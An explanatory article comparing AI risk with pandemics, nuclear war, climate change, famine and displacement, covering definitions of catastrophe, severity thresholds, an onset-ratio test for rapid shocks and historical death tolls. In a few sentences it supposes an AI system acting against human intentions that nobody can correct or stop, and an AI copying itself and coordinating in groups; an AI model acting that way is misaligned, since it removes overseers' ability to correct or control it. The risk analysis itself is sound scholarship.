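# AI compared with pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other global catastrophic risks

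## What is being compared, and how large a catastrophe must be to count

A global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event that seriously harms humanity worldwide. Pandemics, nuclear war and severe climate change are the standard examples, and in recent years many researchers and politicians have added artificial intelligence (AI) to the list. The best-known comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

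Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for computer science, signed the one-sentence statement. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it, as did some professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, but Meta's leaders did not. Four months later Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister of the United Kingdom, repeated the sentence to the United Nations General Assembly (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

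The signatories claimed that AI carries some risk of human extinction and that reducing this risk belongs among the world's priorities. They did not estimate the risk, give a date or describe how AI might kill everyone, and they did not claim that an AI catastrophe is as likely as a pandemic. The Center's headline went further than the sentence beneath it, using the phrase "on Scale with Nuclear War", which a reader could take to mean equal odds or equal deaths. In the same release, Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, made the narrower request that AI risk receive the level of effort the world has put into nuclear risk. Druzin and colleagues add that most experts who give such warnings do not think extinction is probable, but think the odds are unclear and therefore impossible to dismiss.

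The statement was deliberately short. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks from AI, and that a succinct statement might open up discussion. But the short wording makes the comparison uneven. The signatories named the worst possible outcome for AI, extinction, but named whole classes of event for the comparators, and most pandemics leave nearly everyone alive. A person can agree that the most extreme AI risks deserve attention without agreeing that a typical AI accident resembles a typical pandemic.

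### Hazards and impacts

Disaster researchers distinguish the source of a harm from the harm itself. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society or degrade the environment. Its examples include viruses, factory explosions and nuclear radiation. The United Nations General Assembly adopted this definition in 2017. In UNDRR's definition of a disaster, the impact is the total effect of the event, including deaths, injuries, disease and economic loss. UNDRR also counts economic gains, but in debates about catastrophe "impact" nearly always means the harm.

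Between hazard and impact lie the people in the way. PreventionWeb's *Hazard* page expresses this as a product:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Exposure is how many people and things the hazard can reach, and vulnerability is how badly they would fare. Hazard, exposure and vulnerability have no agreed units, so the formula is less a calculation than a reminder that the same hazard can do very different amounts of harm. The same virus may kill few people in a vaccinated population and many in a crowded city without clinics. Likewise, an AI system able to sabotage electricity grids would do little damage where the operators keep their controls off the network.

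Common lists of global catastrophic risks mix these levels. Viruses, nuclear weapons and AI systems are hazards. Famine and forced displacement (people driven from their homes by war, persecution or disaster) are mostly impacts, and several hazards can cause them. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022), for instance, reports that Russia's invasion of Ukraine displaced more than 7.5 million people abroad. Comparing that displacement with the war as a separate risk would confuse a result with its cause. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, point out that large asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and aerosols into the atmosphere and disturb the climate. Any of the three could therefore cause famine by darkening the sky and making crops fail. Yet their book also mixes the levels. Its topics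 range from biological weapons and general artificial intelligence to totalitarianism and social collapse, which are partly causes of harm and partly results.

Lists that mix causes and effects can count the same deaths twice. If a table has one row for nuclear war and another for famine, people who would starve after a nuclear war may be counted in both. Such lists can also lead to badly formed questions. Asking whether AI is worse than famine is like asking whether smoking is worse than lung cancer. It makes more sense to ask whether AI could cause a famine, how likely that is, and how large the famine could be.

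Some of the risks being compared are hard to classify as hazards. UNDRR's 2017 definition excludes armed conflict, which it leaves to international humanitarian law and national legislation, so it counts nuclear radiation as a hazard but not nuclear war. It also treats many slow processes, such as deforestation and sea-level rise, as drivers of hazards rather than hazards themselves. Climate change does much of its damage this way, by making some droughts, floods and heatwaves more likely or more severe. Something that raises the probability or severity of other risks is called a risk multiplier. The official categories also change. The revised list from UNDRR (2025) has 281 hazards in eight types, including a technological and a societal type, and covers cyber threats.

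AI could be a hazard in its own right if a system acted against human intentions and nobody could correct or stop it. It could also increase an older risk, for example by helping a terrorist design a pathogen. Analysts must then decide whether to count the resulting deaths under AI or pandemics. The research organisation RAND (2024), which assessed these risks for the US government, discussed synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms) under pandemics. Counting AI-assisted pathogens there too would lower the total for AI and raise the total for pandemics without changing the overall risk.

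### Where authors draw the line

Bostrom and Cirkovic say that the term "global catastrophic risk" has no sharp definition. They describe the severity of a risk by its scope (how many people it would affect), its intensity (how badly) and its probability. A risk is globally catastrophic when its scope is at least global and its intensity at least "endurable", meaning that it causes significant harm but does not completely ruin people's lives. They count a disaster that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escapes unharmed, but not one that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake. They deliberately left the range between these figures vague. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, however, gave its definition as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion.

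This is a low threshold by the standards of the field, and many past events have met it. The two editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward. Two features of the threshold matter for AI: economic loss alone can meet it, so an AI failure could qualify without killing anybody, and it has no time limit. Ten million deaths would count whether they occurred over a month or over fifty years. The editors admit that the list of past catastrophes depends on how one divides misfortunes and chronic conditions into separate events. Their diagram of risks includes ageing, with a question mark.

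American law defines global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022 and is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, Congress defined it as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), had "harm, set back, or destroy". Dropping "destroy" probably changes little, since anything that destroyed civilisation would also harm it. The lower limit is unclear because Congress gave no test for deciding when harm becomes significant.

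The Act also provides a second, possibly broader way for a threat to qualify. Its definition of a global catastrophic or existential threat includes threats that may cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", with no minimum number of deaths. The examples are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "emerging technologies". They do not name AI. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* lists AI among the subjects that Congress asked for, but it was RAND that interpreted "emerging technologies" as AI and synthetic biology.

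Forecasters need a definition that someone can check afterwards, so they tend to use numbers. The 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament asked participants how likely each hazard was to kill at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Its lead author explains the definition in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In a population of about 8 billion, 10% is 800 million deaths, eighty times the figure of Bostrom and Cirkovic. The time limit makes the threshold even harder to reach. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that nothing in recorded history would meet it. By the essay's figures, the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of humanity, but over decades. A catastrophe can therefore fall outside the definition because it is slow, however many people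 it kills.

In a passage on climate change that Pielke quotes, RAND's researchers considered a higher threshold of 25% of the population, or about 2 billion people. They called it "a very high bar" and put it at ten times the mortality of the 1918 influenza. They found no published study suggesting that climate change could cause a single event of that size, and judged that even a century's cumulative deaths would fall short. The same evidence might well support the conclusion that climate change would meet a threshold of 10 million deaths over a century, so an author's choice of threshold sometimes determines the ranking before the author has examined the hazards.

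Existential risk is the most severe category. Congress defines the term as only the potential for human extinction, but philosophers usually define it more broadly. Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which Druzin and colleagues adopt, covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, accordingly includes irrecoverable collapse and some lasting dystopias. The definition specifies "premature" extinction because humanity will die out eventually in any case. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects extinction alone as a definition, and one of her objections starts from this fact.

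The broader definition matters for AI because some of the feared outcomes leave people alive but permanently without control over their future. Such an outcome would be existential under Bostrom's definition but not under Congress's. Forecasters have loosened the definition of extinction slightly to make it measurable. The 2022 tournament counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction.

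| Threshold | Who uses it | Deaths needed, with 8 billion people alive | Does COVID-19 reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million (0.125%), or none if the cost is high enough | Yes, on estimates of excess deaths |
| Significant harm or setback to civilisation at the global scale | US Congress, in the U.S. Code | No figure | Arguable |
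| 10% of humanity within five years | The 2022 tournament, as in 80,000 Hours | 800 million | No |
| 25% of the population | A threshold RAND discusses, quoted by Pielke | 2 billion | No |
| Extinction | US Congress, in the U.S. Code; below 5,000 survivors in the tournament | Everyone, or nearly | No |

COVID-19 shows how far apart these lines are. It passes the lowest on the World Health Organization's estimate of about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The roughly 7 million deaths that governments have reported would leave it in the vague zone, unless one also counts the economic loss. The Act can be read either way, because Congress listed "severe global pandemics" among its examples without defining "severe", and whether the pandemic set civilisation back depends on how long a setback must last. COVID-19 clearly fails the 10% test, since the 15 million dead were about 0.2% of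 humanity and the virus would have had to kill more than fifty times as many people to qualify.

Catastrophes can also be measured in years of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability, called disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). A Lancet Commission sets its threshold at one billion DALYs. On any of these scales, the phrase "as bad as a pandemic" is too vague to test, because it could mean COVID-19 or a disease fifty times as deadly that nobody has yet seen.

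### Four questions in one

AI can be compared with pandemics and nuclear war by speed, severity and probability. Speed matters because a society can adapt to a slow change that would overwhelm it if it came at once. COVID-19 spread around the world within months, whereas much of the harm from climate change builds up over decades. Severity depends on the worst outcome that the evidence makes plausible. Probability has to be estimated separately, because knowing that a large asteroid could end civilisation quickly doesn't tell us how often one arrives.

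A risk's priority depends on its severity, its probability and what can be done about it. A common way to combine the first two is expected loss, the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one hazard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people, and another has a one-in-ten chance of killing 80 million. Each has an expected loss of 8 million deaths. Anyone who also counts the people who would otherwise have been born later will rank the extinction risk higher. Bostrom and Cirkovic acknowledge that how much higher depends on contested views about the value of possible future lives. Someone who thinks little can be done about the extinction risk may still spend on the other hazard.

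The signatories of the 2023 statement took a position on priority. They also held that extinction is possible, but they said nothing more about severity and did not address speed or probability.

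## Testing whether a change is a rapid-onset shock

A rapid-onset shock is a disruption whose harm grows faster than institutions can respond. No official body uses exactly this test, but the United Nations has two sets of terms that come close. One covers disasters of any size and the other covers worldwide crises, and the role of speed differs greatly between them.

### The official definitions

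UNDRR's *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction* divides disasters by how they begin. A slow-onset disaster "emerges gradually over time", and the examples are drought, desertification, sea-level rise and epidemic disease. A sudden-onset disaster follows a hazardous event that "emerges quickly or unexpectedly", such as an earthquake, a flash flood, a chemical explosion or the failure of critical infrastructure.

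These definitions set no dividing line in days or years, and because they use the word "or", they include an event that develops slowly but takes people by surprise. Epidemic disease is also classed as slow-onset, alongside sea-level rise. That label is defensible because an epidemic begins gradually, with a handful of cases, but governments around the world closed schools and borders within about three months of the first reports of COVID-19. A government therefore can't judge from how a disaster begins whether it will have time to act.

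The other term is "complex global shock". The UN policy brief *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023) defines it as an event that severely disrupts life for a significant proportion of the world's population and has secondary impacts across several sectors. In the brief, Secretary-General António Guterres counted at least two so far this century, the COVID-19 pandemic and the cost-of-living crisis of 2022. He wanted authority to convene an "Emergency Platform" when the next one came. The platform would be a set of protocols for bringing governments, lenders, companies and experts together, with no permanent staff or building.

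The brief lists seven types of shock that the world might face:

- large climatic or environmental events
- pandemics with cascading secondary impacts
- high-impact events involving a biological agent, whether deliberate or accidental
- disruptions to global flows of goods, people or finance
- large-scale destructive activity in cyberspace, or disruptions to digital connectivity
- a major event in outer space
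- unforeseen "black swan" events

AI is not on the list. A cyberattack or an engineered pathogen would qualify as a shock whether or not somebody used AI to create it, and a new kind of AI failure could presumably count as a black swan. Guterres mentions rapid technological advances only as one reason shocks may become more frequent, so he treats technology as a risk multiplier rather than a shock.

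The criteria for convening the platform also leave out speed. The Secretary-General would consider a crisis's severity, reach and complexity, and whether existing mechanisms could handle it. The last criterion comes nearest to the idea of a rapid-onset shock because it concerns the capacity to respond, but it sets no time frame.

*The Pact for the Future* (2024), agreed by United Nations member states, uses a slightly stricter definition. A complex global shock must now affect a significant proportion of countries as well as people, and must require a response from the whole of government and society. An armed conflict does not count by itself, although its effects on other sectors might. On that wording, a nuclear war would qualify through its damage to food supplies or trade rather than as a war. The states did not give Guterres his standing authority, but asked him to "consider approaches"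 to a stronger response. By mid-2025, according to the tracker for *Action 54(a)*, an internal team had mapped the existing mechanisms and written a short paper that included conceptual definitions.

Some commentators do include speed. The Stimson Center's *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* describes the shocks as "sudden catastrophes", although neither UN definition contains the word "sudden". *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) cites an older definition that combines speed with the capacity to respond. In that definition, one mark of a global catastrophic risk is a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector together cannot control. This is close to what a test needs, but it gives no measure of "sudden".

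### Five criteria

The first thing to measure is the time from first signal to peak harm. The first signal comes when somebody who could raise an alarm has evidence of the danger, such as a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases or a season without rain. Peak harm is when the harm per day or per month is highest. The peak is a better endpoint than the end of the event, because the harm from a war or an epidemic can continue for decades.

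The test compares this with the time needed to respond, where a response means action that would prevent most of the remaining harm. People must detect the danger, agree on what to do and then do it. For example, a laboratory might identify a virus within days, ministers might argue for weeks and factories might need months to produce a vaccine.

Geographic reach separates a global shock from a local one, and Guterres's United Nations brief excludes regional crises without worldwide consequences. Reach also affects the response, because neighbouring countries can send doctors after an earthquake, but in a pandemic every country needs its own doctors at the same time. During COVID-19, according to the brief, the global distribution of vaccines became "highly politicized and uneven", so the response reached some places much later than others.

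Both UN definitions also require that a shock spread from one sector to others. In the cost-of-living crisis of 2022, problems with food, energy and finance worsened one another and affected more than a billion people. Expensive fuel raises the price of fertiliser and transport, which raises the price of food, and a government that borrows to subsidise bread has less to spend on fuel. Because these problems are linked, an agriculture ministry cannot stop such a crisis alone.

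Neither definition includes reversibility, but it determines how harmful a late response is. If a payment system fails for a day, most people recover by the end of the week, but nobody can bring back an extinct species. A slow, permanent change may therefore call for earlier action than a fast, reversible one.

### Speed relative to response

In its first *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations (2024) imagines a sudden, worldwide failure of cybersecurity that threatens to leave billions of people without digital services. Governments and companies work together and repair the damage within hours. Although the failure is sudden, the quick repair keeps it from becoming a catastrophe. If the repair took a month, hospitals, banks and food distributors would be in serious trouble.

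The speed of a change therefore means little until one compares it with the speed of the response. The comparison can be written as a ratio:

onset ratio = time from first signal to peak harm ÷ time from first signal to effective response

An event is a rapid-onset shock if the ratio is below 1, because the harm then peaks before an effective response is in place. If the ratio is above 1, institutions have enough time, at least in principle. At exactly 1, the response is in place only at the peak, when half the harm has already happened if it rises and falls symmetrically. A prudent government would therefore want a ratio well above 1.

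Slowing the harm raises the ratio, and so does preparing so that the response takes less time. An earthquake leaves almost no time for either once it has begun, so most of the useful work, such as enforcing building codes, happens years beforehand.

The ratio uses only the two time criteria. How much a low ratio matters depends on reach, spread and reversibility. For example, a lightning strike has a ratio close to zero but does not threaten civilisation.

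### Four worked cases

**Pandemics.** Suppose, with invented but realistic figures, that 100 people have a new virus, that cases double every 4 days, and that a vaccine takes 300 days to develop and distribute. Going from 100 cases to 8 billion takes about 26 doublings, or 105 days. (A real epidemic would slow down before that, as it ran out of people to infect.) The ratio is 105 ÷ 300, or 0.35, so the virus spreads worldwide long before the vaccine is ready. Now suppose that people stay at home and wear masks, which raises the doubling time to 12 days. The same growth then takes about 315 days, and the ratio rises to just over 1, because these measures slow the spread enough for the vaccine to arrive first.

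The example also shows why exponential growth is hard to manage. Halfway through the 105 days, after 13 doublings, there would be fewer than a million cases worldwide, or about one person in ten thousand. Many reasonable people would still think the alarm was exaggerated.

**Famine.** Aid agencies grade hunger in five phases under a system called the Integrated Phase Classification (IPC). The IPC (2025) classifies an area as being in famine, the worst level, when three conditions hold together:

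- at least 20% of households have an extreme lack of food
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished
- at least 2 people in every 10,000 die each day

In a district of one million people, the third condition means 200 deaths a day, or about 6,000 in a month, so a famine classification comes late. The World Food Programme, the UN's food-aid agency, describes Phase 4, in which 15–30% of the population is acutely malnourished, as "the final warning for action". Individual households can also reach the catastrophic level while their area is still below the famine thresholds. Monitoring groups such as the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET, 2024) classify projected as well as current hunger, so they can forecast a famine months before deaths reach the threshold.

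Declaring a famine also takes time. FEWS NET and its partners will not announce or project a famine until a Famine Review Committee has examined the evidence. According to the newspaper Dawn, the committee has up to six experts, and the IPC provides the analysis that governments and others use to declare a famine but does not formally declare one itself. The experts may not have agreed figures to work from. The IPC (2020) reports that analysts in South Sudan could not agree how many people in six counties were in Phase 5, and asked for a quality review on 17 November 2020. The reviewers found some indicators in Pibor county beyond the Phase 5 thresholds and activated the famine review process on 19 November.

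Suppose the first clear warning of a famine comes six months before deaths peak, and food takes three months to buy and deliver. If donors act at once, the ratio is 6 ÷ 3, or 2. If they wait five months for confirmation, the food arrives after eight months and the ratio falls to 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75, even though the famine develops at the same speed. Calculating the ratio for both the fastest response institutions could manage and the response they are likely to give therefore helps to identify the problem. The event is too fast for them if even the fastest response gives a low ratio, but if only the likely response does, they have enough warning and are likely to act too late.

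War can remove the advantage of a long warning altogether, because the response time has no upper limit if an army blocks the roads. A shortage of money can also slow the response. The chair of a United Nations (2026) session on humanitarian affairs opened it by describing crises that were growing larger and lasting longer while the resources of aid organisations were "contracting sharply". Where this makes deliveries take longer, a drought of the same severity will have a worse ratio than it had a few years ago.

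**Mass displacement.** Forced displacement is mostly an impact of other events, so its speed depends on its cause. Villagers on a sinking coast may have decades to move, while people fleeing an invasion can reach the border within days. The Platform on Disaster Displacement's *Key definitions* notes that slow-onset disasters leave more time to plan an evacuation, whereas sudden-onset ones often require urgent humanitarian help.

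The ratio also depends on which need the response addresses. A neighbouring country can turn sports halls into shelters almost as quickly as displaced people arrive, but it may take years to provide them with permanent housing, school places and work. The same displacement can therefore be a rapid-onset shock for housing even when the country can provide shelter in time, and a single ratio for the whole event would hide this.

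Climate change does its harm slowly, but the response is also slow because the world has to replace power stations, steelworks, vehicles and heating systems that last for many years. If the replacement takes forty years and the worst harm arrives in thirty, the ratio is 0.75, the same as for the late food deliveries. By this test even a slow change can be a rapid-onset shock, which sounds absurd. This is a good reason to report the two times alongside the ratio, since thirty years against forty calls for very different policies from three weeks against four.

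Climate change also has tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change sustains itself. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, its surface sinks to lower altitudes, where the air is warmer, and it melts faster. Past a certain level of warming, the loss would continue even if temperatures stopped rising. The melting would still take centuries or longer, so crossing the threshold would cause no immediate disaster, but it would abruptly end the chance to prevent one. For irreversible changes like this, the test should measure the time to the point of no return rather than to peak harm, which makes the ratio much lower. Other systems might change more quickly. The Amazon rainforest produces part of its own rain, so enough clearing and drought could turn large areas into open grassland within decades.

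| Case | First signal to peak harm | Effective response | Usual reach | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Months | Weeks for distancing, about a year for a vaccine | Worldwide | Not the deaths; most activity resumes |
| Famine | Months | Weeks to months, if aid can get through | A district or country | Not the deaths or the damage to children's growth |
| Displacement by invasion | Days to weeks | Days for shelter, years for housing | Neighbouring countries | Sometimes, if people can return |
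| Climate change | Decades | Decades | Worldwide | Partly; some losses are permanent |

### Where the test goes wrong

The result depends heavily on the starting point. *The Causal Mechanisms of Global Polycrisis* (2023) describes a global crisis as the product of slow-moving stresses and a fast-moving trigger that together push a system out of its stable state. For example, an electricity grid can run closer to its limit every year for a decade, and then a single damaged line can black out a region within minutes. An analyst who starts at the damaged line will find a ratio near zero, while one who starts with the first overloaded summer will find that the operators had ten years. Both measurements are informative, so it is best to calculate the ratio from each starting point. If there was ample time before the trigger and almost none after it, the only useful response is to relieve the stress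 in advance.

Scale causes a similar problem. Arif Husain, the World Food Programme's chief economist, told UN News (2024) that a famine can exist in a town, a village, a city or a whole country. Hunger may overwhelm one district in weeks while the world's total food supply barely changes. Similarly, a town can lose its largest employer in a month, in a year when national unemployment hardly moves. Global averages make such events look slow, and local reports make them look like the start of a wider shock. The right scale is that of the institution that has to respond. That may be a town council when an employer is lost, and it is nearly every government at once in a pandemic.

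It is also easy to confuse how soon a danger will arrive with how fast it will grow. For the *Global Risk Report*, the United Nations asked officials, companies, academics and campaigners in 2024 when each of 28 risks would do significant harm to a large part of humanity. For AI and other "frontier technologies", 42% chose the next one to seven years, the highest share for any risk, and 41% chose that period for a new pandemic. IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031* took its headline from this result. The headline does not mean that AI was the greatest worry, because respondents who thought a risk was already doing such harm had to choose a different answer, and 84% did so for false information. Respondents also did not say how quickly the harm would develop once it began. The World Economic Forum's 2026 survey has the same limitation. According to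 Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026*, adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten. Respondents evidently expected trouble later rather than sooner, but the rankings do not show whether it would come gradually or all at once.

### What to measure for AI

AI has no single onset ratio. In its survey, the United Nations defined the harms of AI and related technologies broadly enough to include inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, which are very unlikely to all develop at the same pace. An analyst has to assess one harm at a time, such as job loss, AI-assisted cyberattacks, help with making a pathogen, or loss of control.

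The next step is to decide what counts as the first signal of each harm. It might be the first time an AI system completes a dangerous task in a laboratory test, or the first real attack. This choice could change the result by months or years. It also matters who receives the signal, because a company may learn what its system can do long before any government does, and governments cannot begin to respond until the company discloses it.

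The test should measure how fast the harm itself grows, using figures such as successful attacks per month or jobs lost per year. Test scores and user numbers are easier to obtain, but they don't measure harm. A system's abilities can double without any increase in harm if few people use them. Harm can also rise quickly without any improvement in abilities, for example when a cheap tool reaches many criminals. How abilities translate into harm depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use, so diffusion should be measured separately.

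Reach and spread depend on how many countries and industries rely on the same few AI systems. If banks, hospitals and power companies all use one model, a fault in it could affect them all on the same day. Reversibility depends partly on whether the developer still controls the model. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall the model.

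The response time is perhaps the most neglected quantity. The UN survey has a rough substitute, a rating from 1 to 7 of how well multilateral institutions can identify each risk before it becomes a serious threat. AI and frontier technologies scored 4.2, compared with 5.5 for inaction on climate change and an average of 4.7 across all the risks. These ratings are opinions about one stage of the response and don't include any times. Many response times can already be measured. Software companies know how long their customers take to install an urgent security update, and parliaments know how long it takes to pass a law. A regulator, a power company and an AI developer could also hold a drill to shut down a misbehaving system together and record how many hours it took.

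## Measuring the shocks already on record

Judging whether AI could do as much harm as a pandemic or a war requires knowing how much harm those have done. The table below covers five deadly disasters, one economic collapse, and the current level of forced displacement, which is a continuing condition rather than an event.

The figures for the 1918 influenza and the one for Germany's economic output come from *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic* (Barro, Ursúa and Weng, 2020). The figure for COVID-19 deaths comes from the World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026*. *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft with working notes by Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the tolls for the Second World War and the Chinese famine. The counts of displaced people come from *Global Trends* (2026) and *10 things to know about the Global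 Trends* (2026), both by UNHCR, the United Nations refugee agency. The Somali toll comes from a 2013 study for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and FEWS NET. The other output figures come from World Bank and American national accounts.

| Shock | Deaths | Share of humanity | Economic loss | Duration | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza | 40 million | 2.1% | GDP 6% lower in a typical country | 1918–1920 | Unclear for output |
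| COVID-19 | 22.1 million | 0.3% | World output down about 3% in 2020 | 2020–2023 | Output by 2021; life expectancy still slightly low in 2023 |
| Second World War | 70 million | 3.1% | German GDP per head down 74% from 1944 to 1946 | 1939–1945 | About a decade in Germany and Japan |
| Chinese famine | 29 million | 1.0% | Chinese output down about 27% in 1961 | 1959–1961 | Output by 1965 |
| Somali famine | 258,000 | 0.004% | No agreed figure | 2010–2012 | Severe hunger returned in 2017 and 2022 |
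| Great Depression | No agreed toll | Not known | American output down about 26% | 1929–1933 | Output by 1936 |
| Forced displacement | Not a death toll | 1.4% displaced (117.8 million) | No agreed figure | Continuing | 14.7 million people returned in 2025 |

Deaths and economic losses do not rise together. The Depression cut American output by about a quarter without an obvious surge in deaths, while the 1918 influenza killed one person in fifty but reduced output by much less. Barro and colleagues rank the Second World War, the Depression and the First World War as the three worst economic shocks since 1870, with the influenza possibly fourth. An AI failure that wrecked economies but killed few people would therefore be more comparable to the Depression than to a pandemic.

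### How researchers arrive at a toll

WHO's figure for COVID-19 is about three times the toll governments reported because it is an estimate of excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number that earlier trends would predict. It therefore includes people who were never tested and people who died of other illnesses because hospitals were full. WHO's statisticians also subtract deaths from unrelated crises such as wars and extreme weather, according to its *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*.

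The death toll of even a recent event like COVID-19 remains somewhat uncertain. WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) gave a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million for the first two years. Countries reported a cause of death to WHO for only about a third of the 61 million people who died in 2023.

The death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic is much more uncertain. According to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, researchers in the 1920s put it at about 21.5 million, and a 2002 estimate raised it to about 50 million, with an upper limit of 100 million. That limit is nearly six times the low estimate of 17.4 million cited by Our World in Data, a statistics website. Revisions for single countries can also be large. In *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, Chandra (2013) estimated from population counts that Japan lost about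 2 million people, while death registers had implied fewer than half a million.

Death rates also varied widely between countries, which a global average doesn't show. In Barro and colleagues' data, the influenza killed 5.2% of India's population but 0.5% of America's, and India alone had about 42% of the world's deaths. Poorer countries generally fared worse. Australia imposed a quarantine, kept the virus out until 1919 and lost only 0.3% of its population. The virus was the same or nearly the same everywhere, so most of the difference must come from exposure and vulnerability.

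Estimating the pandemic's economic cost is harder because it overlapped with the First World War. Barro and colleagues compared annual growth in 42 countries from 1901 to 1929 with each country's influenza deaths and combat deaths. Many countries with severe influenza hardly fought, which allowed them to separate the two effects. Each 1% of the population that died of influenza was associated with a fall of about 3% in GDP per head, so a death rate of 2.1% implies a fall of about 6%. The standard error is large, so a loss anywhere from 1% to 11% would fit the data. The data also don't settle whether economies fully recovered or the loss was permanent. For the war, they found that roughly half of the loss was permanent.

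Displacement figures need a different kind of caution because they count everyone displaced on a given date, not just those newly displaced that year. The total was 117.8 million at the end of 2025, down from 123.2 million a year earlier. This was the first fall in a decade, and UNHCR found the total unchanged in April 2026. About 70% of refugees had been in exile for at least five years, while 5.4 million people fled abroad during 2025, according to UNHCR. Most of the total has therefore built up from old, unresolved wars. New displacement can still happen very quickly. After war broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, 3.2 million people in Iran had temporarily left their homes by the end of March, according to *UNHCR reports 129.4 million displaced and stateless people, down from 129.9*.

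Counts of hungry people also differ greatly from counts of deaths. The *Global Report on Food Crises*, an annual survey by UN agencies and their partners, put the number of people facing acute hunger in 2024 at 295 million in 53 countries. The great majority survived. Famines since the 1960s have killed far fewer people than the Chinese famine, but comparing its 29 million deaths with the 295 million hungry people in 2024 would make 2024 look worse.

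### Steinhardt's count of catastrophes

A table of famous disasters cannot show how often disasters happen, because its entries were chosen for their fame. Steinhardt (2023) tried to count them systematically in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He took Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He left out genocides because the war tolls already include most of them, and technological disasters because they had killed far fewer people.

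This gave 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of humanity, of which 33 were wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. He then kept only the "strict" catastrophes, which killed at least 1% of humanity in less than a decade. There are 17 of these, and 11 have happened since 1500. Eleven events in a little over 500 years is a base rate of about 2% a year. (His text counts five wars and four epidemics among the 17, but the table in his draft has four wars and five epidemics. The total is the same.)

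Which events count depends heavily on the cut-off. Steinhardt's working notes put the Chinese famine at 29 million deaths in a world of 2.97 billion people, or 0.98%, just under the 1% line, but historians' estimates of the toll differ by tens of millions. The speed requirement excludes the Mongol conquests, the colonisation of the Americas and HIV/AIDS, which according to the notes has killed 42 million people over four decades. COVID-19 falls well short of the 1% line.

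Steinhardt extrapolates to estimate how often catastrophes kill at least 10% of humanity. Among events in his data that killed more than 1%, those ten times as severe are about a tenth as frequent. This gives a rate of 0.2% a year, or one catastrophe every five centuries. No event since 1500 has reached 10%, and the Second World War came closest at 3.1%. His list has two earlier events that did, the Plague of Justinian in the sixth century (14.9%) and the Black Death (27.2%). Two events in about 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, half the extrapolated one, and with so few cases either rate could be right.

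The Black Death probably met the forecasting tournament's threshold of killing 10% of humanity within five years, although the Astral Codex Ten essay treated it as too slow to qualify. Our World in Data puts the deaths in Europe alone at about 50 million in six years, which is about 11% of Steinhardt's figure for the world population. Many people also died in western Asia and North Africa, for which no one has a comprehensive toll.

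Steinhardt then asks what the catastrophes had in common. He also studied extinctions of other species, and found the same few drivers in both records:

- natural events that are large from the start, such as changes in climate
- organisms that copy themselves and to which the victims have not adapted, such as new pathogens and invasive species
- coordinated groups of humans seeking land, resources or power

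His explanation is that a cause of global harm must either begin at a global scale or have a way to reach it, such as reproduction or organisation. The causes also combine. In the European colonisation of the Americas, disease killed more people than war did, and many of the deaths in the Taiping Rebellion came from drought, famine and disease. His count of 85 includes the Taiping Rebellion twice, once as a war and once as a famine.

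New technology by itself is not on the list. People have invented many technologies and none has yet caused a catastrophe of this size, so Steinhardt argues that novelty alone should not raise anyone's estimate far above the base rate. He worries about AI because it can copy itself and might coordinate in large groups, two properties it shares with the historical drivers.

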